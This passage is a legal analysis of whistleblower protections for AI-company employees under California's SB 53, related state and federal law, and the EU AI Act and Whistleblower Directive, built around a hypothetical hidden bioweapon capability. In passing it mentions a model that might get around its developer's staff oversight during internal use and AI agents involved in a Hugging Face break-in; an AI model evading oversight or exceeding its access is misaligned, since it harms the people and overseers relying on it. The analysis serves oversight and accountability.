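SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer must also not mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework. The text does not limit the ban to published documents, so a letter to a customer or an answer to a legislator could breach it. The first rule applies to frontier developers of any size, but the civil penalty applies only to large ones. An employee of a smaller frontier developer can therefore report a false statement about catastrophic risk even though her employer would not face the $1 million penalty.

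In the running case, the company did not violate the Act by publishing its report at release, even though the report wrongly put the model below the threshold. The Act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. It is harder to say whether the company violates the Act by leaving the report on its website after the employee's finding, when the managers know that it is wrong.

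She could argue that a company keeps making a statement as long as it leaves the statement on its website. Each new customer who opens the report reads that the model is below the threshold, and the company could correct the report in an afternoon. On this view, the company stopped acting in good faith the day its managers read her assessment. The Legislature's instruction to construe the Act liberally also helps her.

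The company would reply that the Act forbids it to *make* a false statement, and it made this one months ago. The exception applies if the statement "was made in good faith", which also suggests judging the statement as of the day it was published. Legislators wrote a 30-day rule for updating frameworks but no such rule for release reports. A developer that learns more about a critical safety incident after reporting it "may" file an amended report but does not have to. It would be strange if the Act forced a company to correct an old report about a risk but not one about an actual injury.

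On these facts alone, the company probably has the better reading. But the answer would change if the company even repeated the old result in a blog post, or sent the report to a new customer as evidence that the model is safe, because it would be making a new statement when its managers knew the truth. The company could argue that its salesperson acted in good faith, having never heard of the later test. That seems a poor excuse if the managers withheld the result from the salesperson, since the Act's ban applies to the developer and not just to the individual who made the statement.

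A new statement can also mislead without being false. "Our pre-release tests found the model below our threshold" would still be true, but most readers would assume it describes the model they are about to buy. If Company A misses its 30-day deadline and then announces that it is following its framework, it has misled people about its compliance, even if the announcement doesn't mention biology.

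The Institute for Law & AI considers the ability to report such statements one of the Act's main advances, because employees can now correct what their companies claim about frontier safety. However, neither section explicitly protects a correction made in public. The safety employee's most useful evidence may be the date her managers received the assessment and the date of the company's next statement about the model.

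### Reports on modified models and on internal use

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A large developer's report must include summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. The company in the running case did this at release. If the model stays the same, the employee's later finding does not trigger another report.

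If the company later releases a substantially modified version, it has to publish again. The company would violate the Act if it left out an assessment showing that the new version gave dangerous help with biological weapons, as long as it had conducted that assessment under its framework. Managers might say that the work was informal research or that it concerned only the older version. The first excuse would be weak if the employee had used the company's standard test and procedure. The second could be strong, so she would need to know whether anyone had tested the new version or relied on her results to assess it.

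The company has some control over when the duty applies, because its framework must explain how it decides that a modification is substantial. But if managers respond to the finding by quietly retraining the model to refuse questions about pathogens, that repair might itself be a substantial modification that requires a new report, even though it would make customers safer.

Such a report need not reveal how to misuse the model, because the Act lets the company redact details of the test where necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or security. The company must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. An employee has a much stronger basis for reporting the company if the result is missing with no sign of a redaction than if the company published a summary with a paragraph blacked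 out.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of *any* assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the company tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. The duty applies even if no harm has occurred and no threshold has been crossed, which makes it the closest thing in the Act to an obligation to report a capability. But it covers only the risk that a model poses when the company's own staff use it, for example because it might get around their oversight. This rule does not require the company to report the danger from selling the same model to the public.

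In the running case, the company would violate this duty only if the facts were different. If the employee's assessment also considered what might happen when the company's own staff used the model, and the company left that assessment out of its next summary, she could report the omission. She might have trouble checking, because the summaries are confidential and an employee who has never seen the company's schedule cannot tell whether one is late.

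### When the unreported incident was not an incident

Now suppose she has found no broken promise or false statement. She believes the company had to report her finding to the Office of Emergency Services as a critical safety incident, and she tells the Attorney General that it did not. The company's lawyers correctly point out that no such incident occurred, so the violation she reported never happened.

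She can still be protected if she had reasonable cause to believe her employer broke the law, but this time she is mistaken about the law rather than her test results. A December 2025 Court of Appeal decision, *Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce*, dealt with a similar mistake.

Manuel Contreras, who drove forklifts for a produce company, discovered that he earned less than colleagues with similar duties. According to CDF Labor Law's *Mistaken Legal Theory Still Triggers Whistleblower Protection* (2025), he contacted the Labor Commissioner's Office, where a deputy told him that the company might be violating the law and directed him to online material about the Equal Pay Act. The company later fired him. But the Equal Pay Act forbids unequal pay only when it is based on sex, race or ethnicity, and Lewitt Hackman's *Wage Complaints in California* reports that Contreras testified he did not think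 his lower pay had anything to do with these.

A jury awarded him more than $182,000. The trial judge set aside the whistleblower part of the verdict, reasoning that Contreras had relied on a law that did not exist. The Court of Appeal reversed, agreeing that an employee can't base a claim on a wholly imaginary law, but the Equal Pay Act was real and Contreras had reasonably misunderstood it. The National Law Review notes that he had a tenth-grade education. The jurors could read the official explanation, and Fair Measures' *whistleblower was wrong but still wins case* stresses that they judged his mistake from a layperson's perspective.

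Like Contreras, the safety employee has overlooked one element of a real statute on the subject. Contreras knew why he was paid less, but did not realise that the reason determined whether the difference was illegal. The safety employee knows that her model has hurt nobody, but does not realise that the statute requires harm.

Her mistake would be harder to excuse than Contreras's. An official had encouraged him to think he had a case, whereas she is responsible for assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, and a court may expect someone with that job to know roughly what one is. Frontier developers must also notify covered employees of their rights and responsibilities under the section, which makes an honest mistake less plausible. But she is an expert in models, not statutes, and the Act's findings link incident reports to the emergence of dangerous capabilities. A non-lawyer who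 read those findings could easily conclude that a dangerous capability was reportable. Her claim is arguable, but relying on this theory alone would be unwise.

How she describes the violation could also matter. If she writes that "the law requires AI companies to tell the state about every dangerous capability", the company will say that she invented a law. If she instead names SB 53's incident-reporting duty and explains why she thinks her finding falls under it, the underlying error is the same, but she has misread a law that exists, which fits *Contreras* much better.

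A mistake about facts should cause less trouble. Suppose a customer falls ill after using the model for chemistry advice, and an employee reasonably but wrongly concludes that the advice caused the injury in a way the definition covers. Later evidence does not make the employee's original belief unreasonable. The deception category also leaves room for reasonable disagreement. If Arnold and Llerena could not settle whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI employee who thought it did would have had a strong claim to reasonable cause.

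The Ninth Circuit's *Veto v. the Boeing Company* (2026) shows that this protection has limits. Christopher Veto made eight written complaints to security staff that he could smell marijuana at work, and about half a dozen spoken complaints to his manager. Boeing investigated and found nothing to support them, and Veto admitted that he had never seen anyone use or possess the drug. The judges decided that no reasonable jury could find his belief reasonable, so the case never went to a jury. The decision is unpublished and does not set a precedent, but it suggests that an AI company might try to investigate a complaint, find nothing wrong, and treat any further complaint as unreasonable.

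That tactic should fail if the employee has a documented test result that the investigation does not account for. The judges contrasted Veto's case with an earlier one, *Killgore v. SpecPro*, in which other members of the whistleblower's team may have shared his belief that they were breaking federal law. If a second evaluator repeats the employee's test and reaches the same conclusion, that would therefore be evidence both about the model and that her belief was reasonable. She also needs grounds to think that the company made no report. The Institute for Law & AI observes that this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have reported an incident, since staff who know about the report are less likely to call the Attorney General.

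### Telling managers what they already know

In the running case, the managers already know everything because the employee told them. Until 2023, some California courts would have held that she disclosed nothing if she went back and told the managers that their silence was illegal.

*Kolla's* settled that a worker can "disclose" a violation to someone who already knows about it. A bartender at an Orange County nightclub complained to the owner that he had not paid her for three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. The lower appeal court held that she had not "disclosed" anything, because the owner was at least aware of the missing wages. The California Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Liu reasoned that disclosing can mean bringing a matter into the open, even if the listener already knows about it, and that the person responsible for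 a violation is often well placed to correct it.

The court also rejected a rule protecting only the first person to report a violation. Several people on a safety team may see the same results, and a colleague who repeats a complaint to managers or the state can also have protection, even if everyone involved has heard it before. SB 53 uses the same word, "disclosing", and courts will probably read it the same way.

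*Kolla's* still leaves a timing problem, however. When the employee first tells her managers about the test, they have not yet had a chance to do anything wrong. Her message reveals a dangerous model, and perhaps an honest mistake in an old report, but no violation. If they fire her that afternoon, the danger-based protection fits her claim more naturally. She might also argue that they fired her because they expected her to report the violation they were about to commit, but that stretches the wording of section 1102.5. Once the company has missed a deadline or repeated the false result, she should send a second message saying so.

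### Proving why the company acted

A company that fires someone for reporting a violation is unlikely to say so. It is more likely to cite her performance or a reorganisation of the safety team. Justice Kruger set out how courts should handle such cases in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022).

Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG through Lowe's stores. He said his supervisor had ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer had requested, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson made two anonymous complaints to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG eventually told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson's evaluations. Lawson was also missing his sales targets. Some months later the supervisor and his manager recommended firing Lawson, and PPG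 did.

A federal trial court ruled for PPG because Lawson could not show that his poor performance was a pretext. The California Supreme Court, answering a question from the Ninth Circuit, held that this was the wrong test. The employee must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the decision, even if legitimate reasons also contributed. The employer must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision for independent, legitimate reasons. The court did not decide whether PPG had retaliated.

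SB 53 copies this test into section 1107.1, so it applies on both routes. If the safety employee had received one poor review before her report and lost her job after it, the old approach would have required her to prove that the review was not the real reason. Now she can accept that the review played a part and still win, unless the company shows convincingly that it would have dismissed her anyway. The company might be able to show this if it had already decided, in writing, to close her whole team.

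Smith notes that an employee does not recover if the employer proves this defence, and Littler's *courts clarify california whistleblower law* reports a July 2025 appeal ruling that the employer then avoids paying her legal fees. If she wins, she may get her job back, lost pay and damages for emotional distress, and punitive damages if the employer acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Smith adds that the civil penalty of up to $10,000 goes to the employee, whereas in 2023 it still went to the state. An employee has three years to sue under section 1102.5, but only one year to complain to the Labor Commissioner.

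### Wrongful discharge

An employee who loses her job may also have a claim outside the whistleblower statutes. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), a man said that his employer had fired him for refusing to join a price-fixing scheme, and the California Supreme Court allowed him to sue for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy. The policy must be important, benefit the public, and have a basis in a constitution, a statute or a regulation made under a statute.

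The plaintiff in *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an inspector at a maker of aircraft parts, had complained to his managers that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. Section 1102.5 did not protect him because it then covered only reports to government. The court still let his wrongful-discharge claim proceed, because federal aviation safety rules expressed a public policy against the practice he had reported. In 2013 the Legislature extended section 1102.5 to internal reports.

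For the safety employee, the wrongful-discharge claim is now mostly a second way of suing over the same facts. It could matter more to an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger but can't identify a violation. She could argue that SB 53 expresses a public policy against hiding catastrophic risks and that firing her violates that policy. A court might be sympathetic, but the Legislature chose to limit protection for reporting dangers to covered employees, and judges would be reluctant to extend it to everyone through a different claim. In *Veto* the wrongful-discharge claim rested on the statutory claims and failed with them. The claim also helps only people who have lost their jobs, so an engineer reassigned to a worse project would need a different one.

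### Misleading investors

Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal and state law, so the employee can report violations of laws other than SB 53. If the hidden capability could force the company to withdraw a major product, investors would presumably want to know. A developer that sells shares while claiming that all its models are below their danger thresholds may be committing securities fraud. Silence alone is usually not fraud, because a company has no general duty to tell investors everything that matters. The employee would need to identify a statement that was false, or misleading without the missing fact.

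Two federal laws offer additional protection. One, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected securities fraud, including to their own supervisors. An employee who suffers retaliation must generally complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are publicly traded. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew through private investment, so an employee at one of them would need to check whether her company, or a parent company, had since registered its shares.

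The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers private as well as listed companies, and it allows double back pay. But the US Supreme Court held in 2018 that the Act's protection from retaliation covers only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so it would not help the employee in the running case, who has told only her managers. Investors in a private developer can also be victims of fraud, so at such a company she could report to the SEC and also rely on section 1102.5.

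According to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a person who gives the SEC information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million may receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected. The firm also notes that awards fell to $60 million in the 2025 financial year, and that the SEC under its current leadership had charged only one AI-related fraud case by March 2026. Reporting to the SEC offers employees useful protection where a company has misled investors, but it is not a substitute for a law about dangerous models. Because the SEC is concerned with whether investors have been deceived, a company could satisfy it with an accurate warning in its filings while continuing to sell the model.

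### What a company can hide without a violation

The claim that concealment *usually* breaks a law is too strong if concealment means only silence. The managers in the running case could probably keep quiet without violating SB 53 if the model is unchanged, the release report was honest and the framework contains no commitments about later tests. The claim becomes more plausible over time, because the company may say something its managers know to be false each time it releases a new version, writes a sales document or gives a public assurance.

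A careful company can reduce that risk. SB 53 requires a framework to describe the developer's approach to each of the ten topics, but sets few minimum standards for that approach. Company C can describe a weak policy accurately and then comply with it, while Company A's employees can report their company even though it made the more responsible promise. Lawyers trying to limit a client's legal risk therefore have a reason to replace "will" with "may" wherever they can, although customers and the public may punish a company whose framework is obviously empty.

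Vague drafting can work against the company. If a clause can reasonably be read as a promise to act on later findings, an employee who reads it that way has reasonable cause to report a breach, even if a court later adopts the company's reading. The company benefits only if its framework is so clearly noncommittal that no one could reasonably read it as a promise.

Staff at smaller developers have even fewer possible breaches to report. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold does not need a framework, and its transparency reports need not summarise risk assessments. If its managers learn that a model can help with a biological weapon and say nothing, an employee may be unable to name a provision of SB 53 that the managers have broken. She would have to rely on the danger-based protection, if her job entitles her to it.

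## The European approach: protection for reporting breaches of the AI Act

An employee who can't name a broken rule in California may be able to name one in Europe, because the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply the most powerful models to assess and reduce those models' risks. A company that learns of a dangerous capability and leaves the model as it is has probably broken that rule, even if the model has hurt nobody.

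The EU protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, so it covers the running case only if the managers' inaction is a breach. Because most frontier developers are American, protection also depends heavily on whether the employee works in Europe.

### Article 87 and the 2026 amendments

Article 87 of the AI Act is a single sentence that applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), to reports of infringements of the Act and to the protection of the people who make them. The directive sets minimum standards for protecting people who report breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety, public health and financial services. Recital 172, which Springlex's *Article 87 Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons* (2024) reproduces alongside the article, adds only that people who report infringements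 of the Act should be protected under EU law.

Article 87 began to apply on 2 August 2026. The first formal amendments to the AI Act had taken effect six days earlier, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They were mainly intended to simplify the Act and postpone some of its deadlines, which raises the question of whether they also postponed whistleblower protection.

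They did not. In the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments go straight from Article 77 to Article 95, and the changes to the timetable in Article 113 leave the general date of 2 August 2026 alone. The long delays concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine their providers followed a year later. (Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but the model in the running case is newer than that.)

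### National laws with closed lists of subjects

The AI Act is a regulation, which binds companies directly. A directive tells Member States what laws to pass, and an employee can't normally enforce it against a private employer. An employee in Berlin has to sue under Germany's whistleblower law, and that law has to cover breaches of the AI Act.

Some national whistleblower laws cover breaches of the AI Act without amendment. France, for example, protects reports of any breach of EU law. Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act of 2023 lists the subjects it covers, and the Directive has a similar list in its annex. In a 2019 note on the final compromise, the Council of the European Union described the annex as exhaustive, although Member States may add to it. The EU has amended the Directive six times, including through its laws on digital markets and crypto-assets, but not through the AI Act.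 Legislators relied on Article 87 of the Act alone, so a country that copied the annex would have no entry for the AI Act.

There are two decent arguments that such a country need not amend its law, since national courts must read national law in line with EU law as far as its wording allows. The first is that the AI Act is a product safety law. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), a commentary from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports AI staff who are considering a report, argues that the Directive therefore covered the Act all along. Germany's list includes product safety and conformity. The second is that the Directive also covers breaches "relating to the internal market", and the first article of the AI Act says that one of its purposes is to improve the functioning of that market.

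Neither argument is reliable enough for someone to risk her job on. A general-purpose model fits awkwardly into a list written with toys and machinery in mind, and a judge can interpret a closed list generously but can't add to it. Countries with such lists should therefore amend them. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the Directive for AI staff before Article 87 applied, expected some countries to be late. They also noted that all Member States had adopted whistleblower laws by July 2025, but that the Commission had found in a 2024 review that several of these laws were deficient in the subjects they covered and in their protection from retaliation.

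### Who may report, and what counts as a breach

Article 4 of the Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, and anyone working under the direction of a contractor or supplier. Former staff and job applicants also qualify. If an interviewer told a candidate that the company's newest model had exceeded the biological threshold, the candidate could report it. The protection from retaliation also covers people who help with a report, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer for it.

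The contractor and the engineer, who face serious problems under California law, therefore have the same protection in the EU as the safety employee, regardless of their job descriptions.

Article 5 of the EU Whistleblower Directive defines a breach as an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats the object or purpose of the rules. The second part covers conduct that is technically lawful but makes a rule pointless. Suppose managers file a new biological assessment under "informal research" to keep it out of the documentation the AI Act requires. Even if this broke no specific provision, an employee could argue that it defeated the purpose of one.

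She may report a breach, an attempt to conceal one, or a reasonable suspicion of either. She may also report a breach that hasn't happened yet if it is "very likely" to occur. This helps with the timing problem in California, where her first message to her managers revealed a danger but no violation. In the EU, she could say that the message concerned a breach her managers were about to commit. But "very likely" is a demanding test, and she might struggle to meet it on the first afternoon unless the same managers had ignored an earlier finding.

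Under Article 6 of the Directive, an employee needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and fell within the Directive's scope. She doesn't lose protection if a later assessment contradicts hers or a court decides that the company complied with the AI Act. This objective test is close to California's reasonable cause standard and likewise doesn't protect a colleague who has only a hunch.

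### Reporting to the company, the authorities or the public

A person may report a breach through her company's internal channel or directly to the authorities. Governments must encourage internal reporting where it would work and carry no risk of retaliation, but she doesn't have to try it first. Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement.

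The employee in the running case simply told her managers. That is enough in California, where she can report to a person with authority over her, but it may not be enough under the Directive. The Directive protects internal reports made "in accordance with Article 7", which refers to the company's official channels and procedures. An employer could argue that a conversation with a manager, or a message to the team, was ordinary work and not a report. She could reply that Article 5 defines internal reporting broadly, and national law may protect her more clearly. Still, she would be wise to submit the finding again through the official channel and state which rule she thinks the company has broken.

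Going public has stricter conditions. Article 15 protects a whistleblower who has already reported to the authorities if nobody took appropriate action in time, usually within three months and at most six. She may go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as a risk of irreversible damage. She may also do so if reporting to the authorities would expose her to retaliation or have little prospect of success.

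A model that helps people make biological weapons, and that anyone can buy today, seems a strong candidate for the irreversible damage condition. The condition covers a breach that *may* be an "imminent" or "manifest" danger, so even if the managers answered that no attack is imminent, she would have a good argument, at least on the Directive's own wording. According to Koivula and Koch, Member States have implemented public disclosure differently, often as a last resort.

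Under Article 15, an employee must first have a breach to report. The danger then affects how soon she may take it to the press, but danger alone is not a ground for reporting.

### Retaliation, trade secrets and the burden of proof

The Directive forbids retaliation, including dismissal, demotion, poor references, blacklisting and psychiatric referrals. It also forbids cancelling a contract for services in retaliation, which is how a company would normally get rid of a contractor.

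An employee who sues must prove that she made the report and then suffered some harm. Article 21 requires the court to presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must then prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". In California, the employee must also show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the decision before the burden shifts to the employer. Suppose a company moves her to a minor project six weeks after her report without explanation. In the EU, the company would have to justify the move even if she hasn't shown that the report contributed to it. Once the burden shifts, however, the Californian employer faces a stricter standard of proof.

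Her test results are probably trade secrets, and she has probably signed a confidentiality agreement, but neither should defeat her claim. She incurs no liability for disclosing information if she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Under the Directive, a report containing trade secrets is lawful if it meets the other conditions. No contract, including an agreement to take disputes to private arbitration, can waive these rights.

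The word "necessary" limits what she can hand over. To show that the model exceeds the threshold, she may need to give the authorities the scores and a description of the test. She would have trouble justifying giving a newspaper the model's advice on growing a pathogen. The immunity also doesn't cover a separate crime committed to obtain the evidence, such as breaking into a colleague's account. The Directive leaves the rules on classified information unchanged, which could matter if the company used classified material to test the model with a government agency.

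### Why no incident is needed

The best argument that EU law covers the running case is based on Article 55, which applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities for that category if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and there is no revenue test. The Act applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. If the developer in the running case sells its model in Europe, Article 55 almost certainly binds it.

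Article 55 of the amended AI Act contains four separate duties. A provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" from the model's development, sale or use; report serious incidents; and keep the model secure from cyberattacks. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the amended text with every change marked.

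No harm has occurred in the running case, but only the duty to report incidents depends on harm. The duty to mitigate concerns *possible* risks. The managers have done nothing about a test result that puts the model above their own threshold for biological weapons, so it would be hard to argue that they have met this duty.

The text of Article 55 supports a duty to assess risks that continues after a model's release, because it includes risks from the *use* of the model, which continues for as long as the company sells it. The Act's recitals also call on providers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously, and to take measures throughout the model's life. The company might argue that it only had to assess the model at release and did so honestly, but it can't easily satisfy a continuing duty with an assessment it now knows to be wrong.

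The employee also has less to calculate than under SB 53, because the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm and doesn't set a minimum number of victims. A systemic risk must still come from the most advanced capabilities of these models and have a significant effect on the EU market or the public, so a minor hazard doesn't qualify. A model's ability to help with biological weapons is a clear example of a systemic risk.

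Article 53 also requires the company to keep two sets of documents up to date, and failing to update either could be a breach. The technical documentation must include the results of the model's evaluation. The information for businesses that build products on the model must give them a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. If managers leave the old result in either file, an employee has a fairly simple omission to report. The company could reasonably withhold the details of a biological test from its customers, but this doesn't justify letting them rely on the opposite of what it found.

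Koivula and Koch give a similar example, in which an employee reports that a model with systemic risk has inadequate protection against cyberattacks. The weakness breaches Article 55 even before an attacker exploits it. Koivula and Koch are less sure about dangers that arise only from a company's internal use of a model, and the Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. An employee who had discovered the agents' abilities during OpenAI's testing, before the Hugging Face break-in, might therefore have had a weaker claim than the employee in the running case, whose model is already on sale.

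### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 is short, and a company could dispute what "mitigate" requires. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show they comply with the Act, makes the requirement more concrete. According to Kodama and Chen, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter, and Meta has declined to.

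When a signatory releases a model, it gives a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report sets out the risk assessment and explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable. After release, the company must monitor the model and gather information that might change this judgment. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined, it must update the report within a reasonable time and send the update to the AI Office. The Code's examples of such grounds include signs that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

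This is almost the same as the running case. The company told the AI Office that the model was acceptable because it scored below the threshold, and a better assessment has now put it above. A signatory that withholds this finding has broken its commitment to update the report, whether or not it also fails to add safeguards. SB 53 has no provision that comes as close to a duty to disclose a capability.

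The managers' best reply is that existing safeguards already kept the risk acceptable, so the new score changed nothing important. That might be true if the original report relied mainly on strong filters and very little on the score, which the employee can check if she has access to the report.

The Code also helps in the cyber variant. According to Kodama and Chen, the risks that signatories must assess include "cyber offense" in general, whereas SB 53 covers only attacks that a model carries out autonomously. A signatory therefore can't dismiss a finding just because a human hacker would direct the attack.

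The Code is voluntary, so breaking a commitment under it does not automatically infringe the AI Act, and Article 87 protects reports of infringements of the Act. An employee whose company has missed an update it committed to under the Code should therefore report a failure to assess and mitigate a systemic risk under Article 55, and cite the missing update as evidence. Because the company relies on the Code to demonstrate compliance, it would struggle to argue that a broken commitment is irrelevant.

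Article 55 applies in full to a company that has not signed the Code, but its employees have no agreed standard to measure it against. The company must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission suggests that the company compare its own measures with the Code's, and warns that it may face more requests for information. If that comparison includes a promise to retest released models, an employee can measure the company against that promise as they would against a commitment under the Code, but few employees are likely to have seen the comparison. A non-signatory has also made no promise to send the AI Office an updated report, so not sending one is, by itself, much harder to call a breach.

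Signatories also promise not to retaliate against any person who gives the authorities information obtained through work about "systemic risks stemming from their models", if the person has reasonable grounds to believe it. The promise doesn't mention a breach of law, so on paper the Code offers danger-based protection that the Directive lacks. But an employee probably can't sue on the promise directly, because the company made it in a code that the Commission oversees. She may do better if the company has repeated the promise in its whistleblower policy, which signatories must tell their workers about every year.

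### When the company has kept quiet lawfully

The case against coverage starts from the example of a more careful company, a non-signatory that takes the employee's assessment seriously. It repeats the test, installs filters that block nearly all dangerous requests, has outside specialists try to defeat them, and updates its technical documentation, but then tells no one. The AI Act requires it to show the documentation to the AI Office on request, but the AI Office hasn't asked, and no rule requires the company to publish the result.

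The employee thinks that the filters will fail one day and that the public ought to know. She may be right, but the company has assessed and mitigated the risk, and has perhaps broken no rule. The Directive has no separate ground for reporting a danger, so if she goes to the authorities and loses her job, the seriousness of biological weapons doesn't by itself give her a claim.

She could fall back on the purpose of the Act, which includes a high level of protection for health and safety, but this would be a stretch. She would have to argue that secrecy about a dangerous model defeats that purpose even if every document is in order. If any danger to health defeated the purpose of the Act, the definition of a breach would have no limits, and legislators would hardly have needed to write one. The Directive's recitals also connect this part of the definition to abusive practices, which suggests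 that it covers tricks for getting around a rule, not honest compliance that leaves some risk.

Her reasonable belief is a better answer to the objection. An employee on the testing team may not know what another team has done about her finding. If the model still answers her test questions months later, she has reasonable grounds to suspect that nobody has mitigated the risk, even if the company has in fact blocked such requests in the product it sells. The objection is therefore strongest against someone who understands the safeguards but disagrees with her employer about whether they are good enough. California treats such disagreements similarly under its older statute.

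The Directive allows Member States to offer more protection than it requires, and some do. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act covers information that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if there is no breach of the AI Act. France protects reports of a threat to the public interest. Several American AI companies run their European business from Dublin, so the Irish law may be more useful to their staff than Article 87.

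### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened an online tool for whistleblowers in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, it is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of certain AI systems that the office supervises. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and answer the office's questions through a secure inbox, all without revealing who they are.

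*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the office aims to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and to decide within fourteen whether the matter falls within its powers. Feedback should follow within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI, which had some input into the tool's policies, adds that only three staff members receive the reports and that they need the whistleblower's consent before sharing anything that identifies her. It acknowledges that outsiders cannot verify these safeguards in practice.

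For more than eight months after the tool opened, secrecy was the main protection for people who used it. The Commission warned at the launch that protection from retaliation would cover reports of AI Act infringements only from 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). Some reports might already have qualified under other headings, such as product safety or data protection. But Article 55 had been in force since August 2025, so for a year employees who reported breaches of it had no sure protection. Someone who made a report in June 2026 and lost her job in September would be in an uncertain position, because the Act has no special rule for reports made before 2 August.

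Managers may be able to guess who made an anonymous report, as in California. If they identify the reporter, the Directive still protects her, provided she met the other conditions.

The tool accepts a wider range of reports than the law protects. When the Commission launched it, it welcomed information about breaches and about "other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The Directive might not protect an employee who reports such a danger without mentioning a breach, so she should name Article 55 in her report, even if the form doesn't ask for it.

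Article 6 of the Directive protects reports to EU bodies on the same terms as reports to national authorities, and only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Koivula and Koch expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which could refer the case to Brussels, but that advice seems too cautious for this kind of case. A national authority would have to pass the report on anyway, and they noted that Ireland had not yet designated anyone to receive reports about AI.

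According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, people with no professional link to a provider can use a separate tool to complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. These include systems that a company builds on its own model.

### Whether an employee in San Francisco is covered

The AI Act binds a Californian company that sells its model in Europe, but it is less clear whether Article 87 protects the company's Californian staff. The Directive gives some support for protecting them, because Article 4 refers to people working "in the private or public sector" and doesn't say where. The policy argument is stronger. Most of the people who assess frontier models work in the United States, and without protection for them, Article 87 would leave out most of the people who could tell the AI Office about a hidden capability.

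It is nevertheless very unlikely to succeed. The Directive instructs Member States to change their own laws, and no Member State has obvious authority over a contract between a Californian company and a Californian employee. A judge in San Francisco would apply Californian and federal law. AIWI uses this example and concludes that a California-based employee can use the AI Office's tool but won't receive EU protection from retaliation. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* also warns that the AI Office can't protect American workers, although it welcomes their reports.

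The usual test is whether EU law governs the working relationship. An employee in San Francisco with an Irish contract should be covered, for example if her company sent her there from Dublin for a year. According to Koivula and Koch, an employee who lives and works in Dublin should be covered even if her contract specifies Californian law. This is because, under the EU's general rules on employment contracts, that choice can't deprive her of the mandatory protections of the country where she habitually works. Citizenship makes no difference. The Directive doesn't cover staff in London, because the United Kingdom left the EU before the deadline for implementing it.

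The employee in the running case may even have less protection if she reports to Brussels than if she reports at home. Section 1107.1 protects reports to the Attorney General and federal authorities, but not to the AI Office. Section 1102.5 covers reports to a government agency, but only if they concern a violation of federal, state or local law, which does not include the AI Act. If the company fires her for telling the AI Office about a breach of Article 55, she may have no whistleblower claim in either the United States or Europe.

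She can reduce that risk by telling the Attorney General about the danger, or about a breach of SB 53, before she uses the European tool. That first report would have its own protection, although she would still have to show that it contributed to her dismissal.

If her company has signed the Code, its promise not to retaliate appears to cover her, because the promise applies to anyone who obtained the information through work for the signatory and sets no limit on location. If the company dismissed her for contacting the AI Office, it would break a commitment to the office that supervises it, which could be awkward for the company but wouldn't get her job back.

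## The view that California's law misses many of the people who would know

An employee in San Francisco has to rely mainly on California law. Critics of SB 53 argue that it leaves out many of the people who would notice a danger, though they accept that it lets some people report one when nobody has broken a rule. They also object to the limits on where staff may report, the contracts that can keep them quiet, and how little retaliation costs a company.

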